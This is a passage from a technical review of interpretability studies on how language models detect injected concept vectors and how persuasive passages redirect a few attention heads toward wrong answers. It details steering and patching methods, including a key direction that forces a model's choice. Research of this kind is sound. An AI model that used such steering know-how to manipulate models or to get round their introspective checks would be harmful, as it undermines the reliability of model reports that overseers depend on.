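With the same layer and strength, the models locate some concepts far more often than others. Zou and colleagues compared the gate heads' responses to 100 concepts that the models located well and 100 that they located poorly. An injection can change an attention score through the key at an earlier position or through the query at the last one. With $q$ and $k_j$ for their values without an injection, and $\Delta$ for a change, the difference in score is

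$$\Delta s_j = \frac{(q + \Delta q)\cdot\Delta k_j + \Delta q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The first term mattered more for accuracy in every model. It depends on the size of the change in the key and its alignment with the query. The main component of the key changes was only 8% to 22% larger for the well-located concepts, but its projection onto the query was 20% to 80% larger. Similarly, on the OV side, the five largest components of the value changes were 4% to 22% larger, while their alignment with the heads' attention was 1.13 to 3.85 times as high. Well-located concepts therefore differ mainly in how well their changes align with the gate heads, though nobody has changed the alignment directly to test whether accuracy changes with it.

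An injection can change a head's output by changing the values the head copies or where it attends. The researchers subtracted one of these contributions at a time from the gate heads' outputs, using the well-located concepts and ordered digits. The table gives the share of correct positions.

| Gate heads' outputs | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
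| Without the change due to attention | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Without the change due to values | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |

So the gate heads work mainly through what they copy, though the contribution from the values includes the part that needs both changes at once. Removing only the five largest components of the value changes did almost as much damage as removing all of them.

### A default "no" in the MLPs

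Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a circuit made of MLP features that detects injected concepts. They injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, asked "Do you detect an injected thought?" and had another language model judge the replies. They traced the circuit with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a dictionary of features. In their account, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. MLPs about 70% of the way through the model were both necessary and sufficient for detection.

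Such results could arise because some concept vectors simply push the model towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took the difference between the average vectors of detected and undetected concepts, and swapped each concept's component along this direction with that of a concept from the other group. Detection of the normally detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%, so this direction alone doesn't account for detection. They got similar results with a direction fitted by regression to separate the two groups.

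The default "no" seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. At a lower injection strength, the chat version detected injected thoughts 10.8% of the time, with no false alarms. Removing the refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The model may therefore fail to report injections partly because it has learned to avoid claiming thoughts of its own.

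Both studies describe a negative answer that an injection has to overcome, and both distinguish noticing the injection from describing it. In Gemma 3 27B, the mechanisms that identify the concept are in later layers and are largely different from those that detect the injection, much as the router heads identify the position in the smaller models. But the studies use "gate" in nearly opposite senses. Macar and colleagues' gate features produce the "No", and an injection reduces their activity. Zou and colleagues' gate heads make the model more likely to report a position when their outputs are taken from an injected run.

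Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate the MLPs and that a language model may misjudge free-form replies. Their own study leaves out the MLPs. The two accounts could describe parts of the same process. In the ten-word task, only attention can bring evidence of the injection to the last position, where MLPs could then suppress the default answer. Path patching from gate heads to MLPs in a single model would test this.

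The role of random directions is less clear. Macar and colleagues report that evidence carriers respond to injections along diverse directions, whereas random vectors produced no more reports than usual in the ten-word task. Both findings could hold if evidence carriers respond to many directions that together make up only a small part of the space.

### Persuasion redirects a few heads

An argument for a wrong answer is an ordinary concept trigger, like the suggestion about Quito. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions with four options. Before the options, the prompt contained either a neutral sentence or a passage that argued for a wrong answer with logic, claims of credibility or emotion. On questions the models normally got right, the passage made them choose the answer it argued for between 30% (Gemma 3 12B) and 55% (OLMo 2 7B)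 of the time.

Sun and colleagues took cases where persuasion had worked and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the neutral prompt. In each model, doing this to one or two "decision heads" restored much of the correct answer's probability. They then replaced only the decision head's attention shares and left the values it copies as they were after the persuasive passage. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's probability, in percentage points.

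| Model | Decision head | Whole output replaced | Attention alone replaced | Attention alone as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.24 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.11 | 65.9 | 56.9 | 86% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.31 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 78% |

Replacing both of Qwen's heads at once raised the probability by 79.7 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this if either head can keep the model on the wrong answer while the other is patched, although changes in probability don't simply add up anyway.

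Unlike gate heads, decision heads are affected by persuasion mostly through changes in where they attend. They attend from the last position to the end of one option and copy that option's identity, whichever option it is. A single direction in the keys largely controls the choice. Strongly increasing one option's key along this direction made the models choose that option 56% (Llama) to 90% (Qwen) of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the intervention had no effect.

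### Replaying and freezing attention

Something earlier in the model must change the keys at the options. To look for it, Sun and colleagues made a second version of each persuasive passage without the name of the wrong answer, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They then patched the outputs of earlier attention layers at the option tokens from one version into the other. This gives the total effect of an earlier layer's output, but some of that effect could bypass the decision heads' attention. Two further experiments separate the routes:

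1. Run both prompts and store the earlier layer's output at the options. The prompt that supplies the output is the donor, and the other is the recipient.
2. Patch the donor's output into the recipient and let later layers respond. Record the change in the correct answer's probability, along with the decision heads' attention shares at the last position.
3. For **replay**, start a new recipient run without the patch and impose only the recorded attention shares. The decision heads copy the recipient's own values. Any change in the answer must come from where these heads attend.
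4. For **freezing**, apply the patch again but hold the decision heads' attention at its original recipient shares. Any change that remains must have travelled by another route, such as a change in what the heads copy.

Let $Y(u, a)$ be the probability of the correct answer, with $u = 1$ if the earlier layer is patched and $a = 1$ if the decision heads have the attention shares recorded in step 2. Then

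$$\text{total} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0), \quad \text{replay} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0), \quad \text{freezing} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

In Pearl's terms, the upstream patch is the cause, replay measures its natural indirect effect through attention, and freezing measures its natural direct effect. Suppose the patch lowers the correct answer's probability by 20 percentage points, replay lowers it by 15, and the patch lowers it by 3 with attention frozen. Attention alone accounts for 15 points and other routes alone for 3. The remaining 2 points appear only when both change together.

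Sun and colleagues found that, in both patching directions, replay reproduced much of the upstream effect and freezing suppressed it. Other influential middle-layer heads accounted for a smaller part of the effect when tested without the decision heads. The researchers plot these results as curves across layers and don't give an overall percentage for each model.

They do give percentages for the heads further upstream. They selected eight that attend from the options to the persuasive passage and patched them all at once. The table shows what share of the gap between the persuasive and nameless passages each patch closed.

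| Model | Persuasive outputs into the nameless run (denoising) | Nameless outputs into the persuasive run (noising) | Interaction effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 46% | −26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 63% | 51 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 55% | −11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% | −6 |

These are total effects, so they include routes that bypass the decision heads. In Gemma, the eight heads seem necessary but far from sufficient. Part of that contrast comes from measuring probabilities, because Gemma is very confident on the nameless prompts. Denoising shifted the logit difference between the correct and wrong answers by a substantial 4.5, but barely changed the probability, which was already close to 100%. Noising shifted the logit difference by 11.9, so the asymmetry remains when measured in logits, which are the better scale here.

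The upstream experiments compare a passage that names the wrong answer with a version that keeps the whole argument but leaves out the name. The researchers used only nameless versions after which the model answered correctly. The comparison therefore traces how the name reaches the options, not how the model responds to an appeal to logic or emotion.

Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence that the decision heads' attention can control the outcome. They trained a small correction to the keys of these heads alone, and accuracy on new questions with persuasive passages rose from 53.7% to 75.1% in Llama, from 67.6% to 79.9% in Gemma, from 48.8% to 90.1% in OLMo and from 52.4% to 75.1% in Qwen. Training the same kind of correction on random heads in the same layers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

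### The same heads in both tasks

Qwen's two decision heads, 24.29 and 24.31, are also its two router heads. Head 29.11 has both roles in Gemma. Head 17.24 has both roles in Llama, although the persuasion study used Llama 3 and the injection study used Llama 3.1. Three researchers worked on both studies, so their methods are similar, but the prompts and measures used to find the heads were different.

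The heads also behave alike in the two tasks. They attend to a token at or just after the end of one item in a list and copy information about which item it is. They are therefore probably general heads for choosing from a list, and both a persuasive passage and an injected vector can make them attend to one item. Lindsey had suggested that models may notice injections through several narrow circuits, some of which reuse mechanisms unrelated to introspection. The router heads look like an example of such reuse. Patching a router head's output for the third word in the injection task into a multiple-choice question would test whether the head carries the same signal in both.

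### An instruction not to mention a concept

An instruction not to mention a concept also puts that concept into the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured how much attention Llama 3.1 8B gives to the words for a forbidden concept. Average attention across all heads was slightly lower than when the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it. But some middle-layer heads attended more to the words when the concept was forbidden. The largest increase was in head 14.4, whose share of attention on those words rose by 0.068.

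This result is correlational, because the experiment measured attention without changing it. The head might help the model avoid the word, or it might respond to the way people phrase prohibitions. In a control where the instruction banned an unrelated concept, average attention to the original concept did not differ significantly. To test whether the extra attention matters, researchers could freeze head 14.4's attention at its level for an ordinary mention and check whether the model still avoids the word.
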